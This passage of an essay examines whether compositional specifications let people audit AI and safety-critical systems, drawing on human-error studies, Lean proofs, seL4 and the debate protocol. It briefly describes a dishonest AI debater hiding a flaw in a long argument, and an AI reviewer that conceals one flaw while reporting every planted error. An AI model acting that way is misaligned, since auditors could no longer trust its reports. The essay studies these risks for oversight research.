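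The theorem is correct, but that conclusion goes too far. If each agent's contract lists its capabilities, an auditor who knows that a password and a connection together give control of the battery can find the danger from the two lists. The theorem shows that recording only the verdict "safe" for each agent is not enough, much as the verdict "stable alone" was not enough for the two controllers. Listing an AI agent's capabilities may still be very difficult, because nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do.

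*Safety is Non-Compositional* also states that this failure can't occur in a graph that has only ordinary links between pairs of capabilities. That holds if both agents can use the same links, because every route then starts from a capability that one of them already has. The town's office and plant networks contain only ordinary links, but the failure still occurs because each network has only some of the links.

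Richer contracts may also become too long to help, since a contract that grows after every surprise may end up as long as the part it describes. The sufficiency claim is useful only for properties where each part's description is known to be enough and is short enough to read.

### Parts that learn from each other

Learning systems may be a case where nobody has found such a description. In a post for the CyberCat Institute (2024), Hedges argues that one kind of learning is compositional and that a closely related kind is probably emergent.

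The compositional kind concerns inference from effects to causes. Suppose the weather affects demand for electricity, and demand affects a warning light at the substation. Half of all evenings are cold. Demand is high on 80 percent of cold evenings and 20 percent of mild ones. The light is red on 90 percent of evenings with high demand and 10 percent of the others. If the light is red, how likely is the evening to be cold?

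An engineer who understands the light can work out that demand is high with probability 0.9. A meteorologist can work out that the evening is cold with probability 0.8 if demand is high and 0.2 if it is low. Combining their answers gives

*P*(cold | red) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

which is also the answer from a single calculation for the whole chain. Hedges calls the general result the chain rule for Bayesian inversion. The engineer does need one figure from the meteorologist's side, the overall chance of high demand. If the forecast raises the chance of cold from 50 to 90 percent, the chance of high demand rises from 50 to 74 percent, and a red light now means high demand with probability 0.96. As in open games, each part has to specify its response to a context that the other parts supply.

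Exact calculations like this are too slow for large models, so engineers train approximations. Hedges describes Toby Smithe's method for training each part's approximation separately. If engineers finish training the part for the light before training the part for the weather, the combined result converges to the right answer. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that training both at once also works. Hedges calls the method passive inference because the predictions, such as how cold affects demand, stay fixed throughout.

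In active inference, as Hedges uses the term, the parts learn their predictions at the same time. When the weather part changes its prediction of demand, it changes the context in which the light's part is learning, and the light's part in turn changes the inferences that reach the weather part. Hedges and Smithe think that the compositional result then no longer holds, and that the parts can settle on false beliefs even if the world doesn't change. In that case, an auditor could find nothing wrong with any part's learning rule and still be unable to conclude that the whole will learn the truth.

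This is a conjecture, and the post offers neither a proof nor an experiment. It concerns the process of learning, so if engineers stop the learning and freeze the result, auditors can examine the frozen model like any other. They lose that option if the system continues to learn while it runs the town's battery. Hedges hopes the emergence could be responsible for intelligence and creativity, but an auditor would probably find it less welcome.

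### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Long arguments can defeat step-by-step checking too. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem with debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A dishonest debater can construct a long argument in which every step looks sound. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong, so a judge who checks each step finds no error.

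In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which one system divides a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so nobody has to locate a flaw in the argument. They proved that a system can win by arguing honestly under certain conditions, including that the conclusion not depend on very small errors in the estimates. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be right may well fail this condition. If each step independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance.

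## Do people find mistakes more reliably in specifications built from parts?

An auditor can misread a contract even when it leaves nothing out. Advocates of composable specifications expect smaller pieces to reduce such misreadings, but nobody seems to have tested that directly. A good test would plant the same errors in two versions of a specification, one built from parts and one in a single piece, and count how many errors readers of each version caught. The closest published experiment measured understanding instead, and students understood a divided specification better. Other experiments suggest that people who understand a formal text can still be bad at noticing its errors.

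### One long block, six pieces or eighteen

In *The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications*, Finney, Fedorec and Fenton (1997) tested 65 computing students who were finishing a one-semester course in Z. Z is a specification language that uses set theory and logic, and its users group formulas into blocks called schemas. Each student got one of three versions of a specification for a company's telephone directory and had an hour to answer 20 questions about it.

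| Version | Students | Length | Mean score out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single schema | 23 | 121 lines | 20.5 |
| Six main schemas of about 20 lines | 23 | 159 lines | 26.7 |
| 18 smaller schemas | 19 | 165 lines | 27.5 |

Both divided versions did significantly better than the single block. The difference between six schemas and 18 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). The study was too small to show whether finer division helps, since the results are compatible with a gain of nearly seven points or a loss of five.

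A gain of six or seven marks is useful, but even with the divided versions, students who had about 40 hours of teaching in Z got less than half the marks on questions about a specification of a telephone directory. The questions asked them to find a relevant line, explain the notation, describe a line's purpose or add a feature, but not to find a fault.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the rules for joining parts, because all three versions described the same directory in the same language and differed in how the text was divided. Its results support the advice to write in pieces of about 20 lines, and programmers could follow that advice in Python.

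Where a specification is divided also affects how well people understand it. Finney and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which Mitchell and others reorganised an existing Z specification. The new version made the whole easier to understand but the parts harder. The designer of a specification for team audits may therefore have to choose between helping the specialists who read the parts and helping whoever checks how the parts connect.

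### How readers handle a wrong statement

The strongest recent evidence about catching errors comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). In the study, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions that a language model had written for short functions. Each assertion was a small specification of what must be true of the function's result. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49 percent of the wrong ones as wrong, about what they would get by guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

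The programmers' accuracy on correct and wrong assertions differed most for a function that finds the common elements of two lists, the same task for which expert reviewers had approved GPT-4's empty-list specification. The wrong assertion compares the result with a list that may contain repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10 percent of the programmers who judged this assertion saw that it was wrong, whereas 92 percent recognised the correct one.

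Plain English explanations didn't improve accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Incomplete explanations led to worse judgments than exact ones did, and made people more confident than no explanation did. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experienced programmers did better. People who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for people who accepted one.

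Some of this evidence favours small, separate statements. Ten programmers thought aloud in follow-up sessions, and they tended to find assertions easier when they could compare them clause by clause with what the function should do. One participant noticed that a clause requiring whole numbers was missing. Programmers also did better on assertions that contained type checks. But every assertion in the experiment was short enough for a survey question, so it would be hard to divide a specification much further, and people still missed half of the wrong ones.

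People do even worse when they have to work out what a specification allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which can express statements such as "between six and eight in the evening, the load never exceeds 10 megawatts". Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

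Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, participants missed this more often than not. Siu and colleagues suspect that they stopped after finding one winning plan. An auditor of the town's battery would make the same mistake if they approved the specification after finding one cold evening on which the controller copes.

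Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English with one statement per line, and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They also didn't make significantly more errors on more complex specifications, although the longest had only 49 symbols. These results make it less likely that displaying the parts more clearly will be enough for people to find mistakes reliably. They are weaker evidence against composition itself, because participants always had to judge the whole specification and had no rule for doing so from its parts.

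Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. None included a test of this claim on anyone except the authors.

Meaningful names may be part of the trouble. In an earlier experiment, Finney and colleagues found that such names helped people understand Z. But Siu and colleagues report experiments by Rick Vinter in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a Z formula mentioned real things. A variable called "battery" is easier to read than one called *x*, but readers may assume it behaves like the batteries they know.

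### Misreading a single formula

Building a specification from small parts doesn't help people find mistakes if they misread the smallest parts. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The idea for the study came from a research talk whose short introduction to this logic contained a mistake. Two of the study's authors noticed it, but the speaker and the rest of the audience did not.

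They asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Readers often misunderstood "until". In this logic, "the battery supplies power until the factory stops" guarantees that the factory will stop. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11, along with two of the researchers, thought the formula would also be true if the factory ran forever and the battery always powered it.

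When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". Without it, "if the load is above 10 megawatts, the battery discharges" applies only to the first moment, so the battery doesn't have to discharge if the load goes above 10 megawatts later.

People made about twice as many mistakes writing formulas as reading them, which favors having AI systems write specifications and people check them. But the researchers still misread about one formula in seven. Better notation can help with some of these mistakes. Students misunderstood an operator called "after", so Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state" for a later group, and the new name seemed to work better.

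### Types and transparent models

Several experiments have tested how types affect programmers' work. In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) compared Java, which checks types before a program runs, with Groovy, which they used as Java without type labels. They measured how long programmers took to finish each task.

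Types saved programmers time when they had to use unfamiliar, undocumented code or fix type errors. Types made no significant difference for semantic errors, where the types are right but the program does the wrong thing. An earlier experiment with 31 people had found the same pattern. The misplaced minus sign in the town's battery model is a semantic error.

Programmers without types looked at different files more often, which suggests that a type label can also save a reader from searching the rest of the system. However, Hanenberg and colleagues also describe an experiment in which types helped with three tasks and slowed people down on two. In another, 49 people spent an average of 27 hours each on two large tasks and finished one of them faster without types.

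Making a model readable can even make its errors harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features of an apartment.

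People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though they understood the model better and the formula showed exactly where the error came from.

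In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it came back, but not for people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so the results may not carry over to engineers who audit a grid. But an audit could adopt both remedies with little effort. The software could have a grid operator estimate the load on a cold evening before showing the model's answer, and it could highlight evenings unlike any in the town's records.

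### Mistakes spread over several parts

Dividing a text can also make some mistakes harder to see. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood analysed the defects that people found hardest to spot when inspecting object-oriented code, which is divided into many small units. Many of these defects were "delocalised", meaning that the information needed to recognise them was in several places. A specialist who reads only one part has little chance of finding such a defect, however carefully they read.

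Recent work on formal mathematics shows how varied these mistakes can be. *Formal Conjectures* is a collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, and the 2026 paper of the same name classifies the errors such statements can contain. Some errors are in the Lean text itself, such as a missing pair of brackets. Others come from conventions that the original text left unstated, or from a mistake in the original.

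A reader can also look directly at an error and miss it. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose a modeller defines spare capacity as 10 minus the load and requires that it never be negative. If both numbers are natural numbers, a load of 12 gives a spare capacity of 0, and the requirement is met however badly the lines are overloaded. The formula and its types look right, so an auditor can catch the error only if they know how Lean subtracts natural numbers.

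In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), AI agents translated a larger body of textbook material into Lean and often missed assumptions that the textbook had introduced far from where it used them. In one case, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem because an earlier definition lacked a condition and the agent couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. If agents build workarounds on a false definition, people have to undo everything that depends on it.

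A human expert can find the missing condition by tracing which statements depend on which. This is a good argument for making the connections between parts explicit. But the failed proof first revealed the problem, and a specification with the same fault might have caused no failure.

People still catch errors that software misses. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examines a well-known set of mathematics problems and the AI systems that translate them into Lean. In one comparison, an automated judge accepted 97.5 percent of a translator's statements, while human evaluators accepted 62.7 percent. For a better translator, the figures were 98.4 and 90.6 percent. The existing problem set also contained 16 formal statements that couldn't be proved as written.

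### Asking about examples

The largest improvement in any of these experiments came from letting people avoid the formal text. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs from a user's request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user judge which output is right. If the request is for the common elements of two lists, the user might have to decide whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. Answering no rules out every candidate that keeps the repeated 2.

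In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. The study was small, the programming problems were short, and the developers judged programs rather than specifications. Lahiri lists larger systems and specifications that must fit with existing ones among the open problems.

The same method would work well for the town's model. Suppose the software has two versions of the battery, one of them with the misplaced minus sign. It could show a grid operator this question: "Demand is 9 megawatts and the battery is charging at 2. Is the load 11 or 7?" Anyone who has worked on the grid can answer that, and the answer shows which version is wrong. But somebody has to generate the correct version as well. If every version contains the same mistake, they all give the same load, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

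People also need to know what the parts are for to ask good questions about them. An operator can say what the load should be, but might have no opinion about an internal number that a modeller introduced to simplify a proof. This is another reason to divide a specification into parts that engineers recognise.

### Tools for reading composed models

Several groups have built software to make composed models easier to work with:

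- CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is a website where people build models together and can view them as diagrams. It knows the rules for each kind of diagram, so it can check whether a model obeys them.
- StockFlow is a software package for models of epidemics and similar processes. Its diagrams have boxes for groups of people, such as the infected, and arrows for the flows between them. Modellers can build two diagrams separately and join them at the boxes they share.
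- The CyberCat Institute's open-game engine lets a modeller assemble a game from blocks and checks whether a proposed set of strategies is an equilibrium. If it isn't, the program shows which player could do better and how.

None of the three seems to have a published test of whether readers understood a model better or corrected more of its errors. The open-game engine has the most promising feature, because a profitable move is a concrete example that people can judge without reading the code. StockFlow would be easy to test. Researchers could reverse one arrow in an epidemic model, give some epidemiologists the joined diagrams and others a plain list of equations, and see which group noticed the error more often. ARIA's planned interfaces need a similar test.

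Some studies ask readers for their opinions of formal specifications. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated 70 pairs of programs and specifications from 1 to 5 on how well the specification explained the program and captured its purpose. High ratings are poor evidence that readers would catch an error, because Kaufman and Murali's programmers were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

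*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) comes closer to the question about parts. It includes a survey of 25 people on whether a hierarchical form of temporal logic makes robot tasks easier to specify. But the researchers excluded responses with low accuracy on the factual questions, and how common those responses were matters for auditing.

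*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) sets out a better design for an experiment comparing Lean with another formal language. Someone other than the authors will write the questions from a plain-English description of what each specification should do. One question in each pair will have no answer in the specification, and one specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory. The same design could compare a specification built from parts with one that isn't.

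### From one part to two thousand

Small rates of error add up in a large specification. Suppose a specification has 2,000 parts, 1 percent of the parts contain a flaw, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the flaws. On average there are 20 flaws, and the reviewers miss two. Each part has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of containing a flaw that they miss. If the parts are independent, the probability that no flaw remains is

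0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135,

or about 14 percent. To make it 95 percent, reviewers would have to catch about 99.7 percent of the flaws.

A 90 percent detection rate is optimistic. At the 49 percent that Kaufman and Murali measured, about ten flaws would remain, and the chance that none remained would be about 1 in 28,000. The programmers in their experiment also rejected 26 percent of the correct assertions. At that rate, reviewers would reject about 515 sound parts along with the ten flawed ones they caught, so someone would have to sort through roughly 50 false alarms for every real flaw. These estimates are rough, because half the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and reviewers who expect a flaw in one part out of a hundred will probably accept more parts, both sound and flawed.

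A second reviewer helps a lot if the two reviewers miss different flaws. If each independently catches 90 percent of the 20 flaws, together they miss only 0.2 on average. But some flaws are hard for almost everyone to find. Suppose 18 of the 20 are obvious and the other two are like the common-elements assertion, which 90 percent of programmers missed. One reviewer then catches 91 percent of the flaws on average, but two reviewers together still miss 1.6.

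The reading itself is manageable. *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems*, by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, describes studies in which students inspected about 100 lines of Java an hour. If each of the 2,000 parts has 20 lines, reading them all once at that speed takes 400 hours, or two weeks for a team of five. This doesn't include checking the connections or rereading parts that reviewers reject.

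Composition could help most by reducing the number of parts that have to be right. If only 200 of the 2,000 parts can affect the load on the town's lines, the original reviewers leave an average of 0.2 flaws among those parts, and the chance that they leave none is about 82 percent. They could use the time they saved to read the 200 parts again. But they have to trust the wiring diagram to know which 200 to read, and if the diagram omits a wire, they could miss a part that affects the load.

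## Can a large system be audited without a compositional specification?

People can accept a large system without reading most of it. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a 17-million-line computer-checked proof that nobody had read in full. This doesn't refute the necessity claim, because the part they had to read was short and built in layers. Other apparent counterexamples have a similar weakness. The uniqueness claim is harder to defend, because engineers already build and check typed systems without category theory.

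### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, written entirely in Lean code, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, although one person would need about 85 working years to read the code at 100 lines an hour, the speed at which students inspected Java.

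Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
- Could the proof depend on a fault in Lean's kernel?

Only the question about the statement requires people to read mathematics. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short: every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formal version also excludes the input 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but must have a value in Lean.

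Even a two-line formal statement can be wrong. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though it compiles.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was safer because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof. They had also used the surrounding theory to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions had been badly wrong.

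*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' announcement, describes the other checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. To rule out a similar-looking but different theorem, volunteers wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. This check is worth doing. In October OpenAI had released 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, by Buzzard's count, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so.

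Several checkers then accepted the exported proof. The community had good reason to use more than two. The kernel fault that Lean's developers fixed on 28 July had let through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that a week-old version of the main independent checker had accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug.

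Two of the checkers in November were new programs, each with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy human supervision. Claude therefore helped write both the proof checked in November and one of the programs that checked it. That would be worrying if the community had relied on con-leche alone, but Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's consistency proof, and third parties had written other checkers in different programming languages.

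Defenders of the necessity claim can reply that these points concern the proof, while their claim is about specifications. The specification here is the statement being proved, which is compositional, and every term in it has a type. The zeta function is defined using complex numbers and limits, which are themselves defined in simpler terms, and reviewers could approve each layer separately. The case would then support what proponents of guaranteed safe AI already believed about controllers, that people can trust something huge and opaque if they understand what it provably does.

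### When the statement itself is long

A world model would make the statement much longer than one sentence, so problems with long formal statements are closer comparisons. According to Xena, formally stating the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of it. The statement relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

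That is reasonable evidence in this case. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and have no proof. However, if someone had defined an entry too broadly and let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true.

In the model of the town's battery, the dangerous errors are those a proof wouldn't expose. If the model leaves out heatwaves, or if the misplaced minus sign makes charging appear to reduce the load on the lines, the controller becomes easier to prove safe. A successful proof is therefore very little evidence that the model is right.

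The town could still test its definitions by proving other properties of them, as mathematicians do. For instance, the energy drawn from the grid should equal the energy customers use plus the energy added to the battery, if we ignore losses. An attempt to prove this would fail and expose the minus sign. But proofs about the definitions would not show that the real lines carry less in hot weather.

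The Riemann case carries over only partly. It shows that people can leave an enormous proof to machines, but a world model is part of the statement, which people have to read. If the statement runs to thousands of lines, dividing it up seems the obvious way to check it. For example, different experts could each take a few of the 26 sporadic groups, so nobody would have to understand them all.

### A kernel with tangled parts

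The operating-system kernel seL4 seems a better counterexample, because its parts depend heavily on each other, yet people can read its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) write in *seL4* that kernels generally have "highly inter-dependent subsystems". They proved that seL4's C code does only what its abstract specification allows. That specification describes the effect of each request a program can make of the kernel, but not how the kernel carries it out.

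| Text | Lines in the proof language |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 |
| Detailed design | 13,000 |
| C code, after translation | 15,000 |
| Whole proof, with its libraries | 200,000 |

An auditor who trusts the proof checker can skip the proof and the C code and read the 4,900-line specification instead, which Klein and colleagues describe as simpler and faster to reason about. The auditor must still accept some assumptions, which in 2009 included the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware.

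The kernel's proof relies on more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does, and most of them are interrelated. For example, if a permission to reply to a program's thread exists anywhere in memory, that thread must be waiting for a reply. No function can be checked against this rule in isolation, because code in a distant part of the kernel might break it.

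This means some changes require a great deal of proof work. When the team added a request that bundles several existing ones, adjusting the proof took less than a person-week. Adding the reply permissions changed less than 5 percent of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort. A town that revises its grid model every few months could hardly keep up with many changes like that.

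*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) attributes the tangle partly to the kernel's small size, which brings "a high degree of interdependency". By then the team had maintained the proofs for almost a decade, and the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. The team had also proved security theorems, for example that the kernel enforces its access rules. Klein and colleagues argue that these theorems describe more directly what people want from the kernel, so an auditor who cares mainly about security can begin with them.

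I don't think seL4 is large enough to settle whether people can audit a large system without composition. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read its abstract specification in 49 hours, and the claim that composition is necessary applies only above some size. seL4 is also more compositional than its tangled structure suggests. Its proof is divided by function, and each function has conditions that must hold before and after it runs. The proof also holds whatever user programs do, even if they attack the kernel, so nobody has to audit a model of them.

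CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale University, splits both code and proofs into more than 30 small layers (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016, *CertiKOS*). Each layer adds one feature, which makes its proof much simpler. A talk by the same group, also called *CertiKOS*, gives the kernel's size as 6,500 lines of C and assembly, somewhat smaller than seL4. But CertiKOS can run on several processors at once, which the seL4 team left out of its 2009 proof because it makes proofs much harder.

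CertiKOS took about two person-years, compared with 11 for the work specific to seL4's proof. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the seL4 team went first and CertiKOS built on an earlier kernel from the same group. Still, the two projects suggest that composition is optional for a kernel of this size and becomes more valuable as the problem gets harder. Neither team tested whether outsiders find mistakes more easily in one specification than in the other.

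### Specifying the whole and leaving the parts alone

Another way to avoid a large compositional specification is to write a short specification for the whole system. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys what it could mean to specify a neural network. For the self-driving car's pedestrian detector, Seshia and other verified-AI researchers propose specifying the car and deriving from that what the network must do.

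A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, plus 10 metres if it takes half a second to react. For the car to stop in time, the network must detect a person standing in the road from at least 35 metres away. This requirement refers to positions on the road, so engineers can write it without defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

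Some parts may need no requirement. Suppose the town's controller uses a neural network to forecast demand so it can buy electricity when prices are low. If the controller always starts the evening with 2 megawatt-hours in the battery, it can cover the evening peak however bad the forecast was. A bad forecast costs money but doesn't overload the lines, so an auditor who cares only about overloads can ignore the network.

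Proving a safety property of the whole system is a real alternative to auditing every part, but it shortens only the safety specification. A proof that a self-driving car never hits anyone also needs a world model that covers wet roads, worn brakes and people who step out from behind a bus. "The lights stay on" is a short requirement for a national grid, but the world model needed to prove it could include thousands of power stations.

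Engineers can keep the world model short too, by making it coarse and pessimistic. Dalrymple and colleagues note that making a model more abstract can make verification easier but the model less accurate, and that one system can combine rigorous models of its machinery with weaker models of society. The town did this when it replaced its whole model of customers with a single assumption about evening demand.

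That assumption needed a time limit, because no controller could pass if demand might stay at 12 megawatts all day. In general, the model must include enough detail to rule out disasters that can't really happen. For some systems, the model may fit on a page, and people could audit it without a theory of composition. I doubt a page would be enough for a model that combines an epidemic with a power grid.

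### AI systems that read for the auditor

The claim that an audit needs a compositional specification depends on the limit to how much text one person can understand. An AI system could read a specification with no natural parts and then question it, search it for errors or summarise it for an auditor.

Some evidence suggests that AI models could help with such an audit. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written by hand. Torres reports that readers who used AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers followed. For specifications, the most relevant result is still that 15 developers judged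 AI-written code much more accurately when a tool asked them about examples.

However, none of this measures whether auditors with an AI assistant catch more errors in a large specification. Research on writing specifications doesn't measure this either. *KerSpecGen*, for example, uses language models to draft kernel specifications, but scores the drafts by their similarity to reference texts. AI reviewers can also be too lenient, like the automated judge that accepted far more of a translator's formal statements than people did.

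What an auditor has to trust depends on what the AI system delivers. If the system finds an evening for which the model being audited gives an absurd load, a grid operator can recompute the load by hand without having to trust the system. If the system reports that it searched everything and found nothing, the operator has to trust that it searched well and that its report is true.

Auditors could test such a system with planted errors. If they plant 50 and the system finds them all, its miss rate for such errors is probably below 6 percent, because a system with a 6 percent miss rate would find all 50 only about 5 percent of the time (0.94⁵⁰). But real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, and a system concealing a particular flaw could report every planted error and omit that flaw. Ammann lists how much AI can help with formal methods as an open question, because the answer depends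 on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

Work on the Riemann proof illustrates the difference between a check and a summary. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running a full check of the Lean code with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The check covered 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein published the scripts, so sceptics can rerun them without AI.

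Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and states openly that it proves none of them outright. A less careful summary could have hidden this gap, and a reader who couldn't follow the Lean code could not easily have noticed.

An AI system could avoid most of the trust problem by rewriting an untidy specification in well-chosen parts and proving in Lean that the two versions mean the same. A checker would verify the proof, so auditors would need to read only the tidy version. This requires the untidy version to have an exact meaning, which many scientific programs lack. If this works, modellers won't have to write compositionally, although auditors will still read a compositional specification.

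### Composition without category theory

Most of the typed, layered systems in these examples owe little to category theory. Lean's types come from type theory, a branch of logic. Type theory has deep links to category theory, but a reader can check Mathlib's definition of the zeta function without knowing them.

Contracts between software components offer stronger evidence, because people have attacked systems built with them. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to make vehicles harder to hack. Professional attackers first showed that they could take over a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They described the software's architecture in a language called AADL, attached assume-guarantee contracts to the components and used a tool called AGREE to check that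 the contracts implied properties of the whole system.

The result had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The researchers proved, among other things, that the quadcopter ignores any message without valid credentials. The attackers then had six weeks with the full source code and could not break in. Fisher and colleagues excluded attacks on the hardware, and radio jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The contracts covered software, which is much easier to describe exactly than a town's electricity customers.

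Other tools also hide the inside of a component. In *Ivy*, a language for verifying programs that run on networks of computers, each module has a visible specification and an invisible implementation, and other modules can rely only on the specification. In *The Science of Deep Specification*, Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017) expect engineers to routinely build large verified systems from smaller verified components shared by many projects. An earlier abstract with the same title, from the same project (2016), says that dividing a system well depends on the "artful choice of interfaces", and this is still true when category theory is used.

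Engineers can model physical systems in Modelica by describing each component with equations and joining components at typed connectors. When they join two electrical terminals, the software sets the voltages equal and requires the currents to sum to zero, so engineers don't have to decide which terminal is the input. Modelica would suit the town's battery well.

ARIA considers Modelica inadequate for its programme. In its view, such languages can't express probabilistic models of real systems or track their versions, let alone express proofs that a neural controller meets a probabilistic specification. A modeller in the town could describe the battery in Modelica, but would need other tools to state and prove that the risk of an overload is below 1 in 10,000.

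Probabilistic programs, which can make random choices, fill part of this gap. Programmers can combine them like any other functions, and Dalrymple and colleagues call them a promising way to write world models. But an ordinary probabilistic program gives every uncertain event a probability, and the town can't do that for the factory's night shift.

Adding such events is harder than it looks. Suppose the town has two power lines and exactly one fails, each with probability ½. The factory draws power from one of them, and nobody knows how it chooses. An overload occurs if it chooses the failed line. If the factory chooses before the failure, the risk of overload is ½ whichever line it picks. If it chooses afterwards, the worst-case risk is 1, because it might pick the failed line every time. Two modellers who wrote the same two steps in a different order could therefore get very different guarantees,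 even if neither step was meant to depend on the other.

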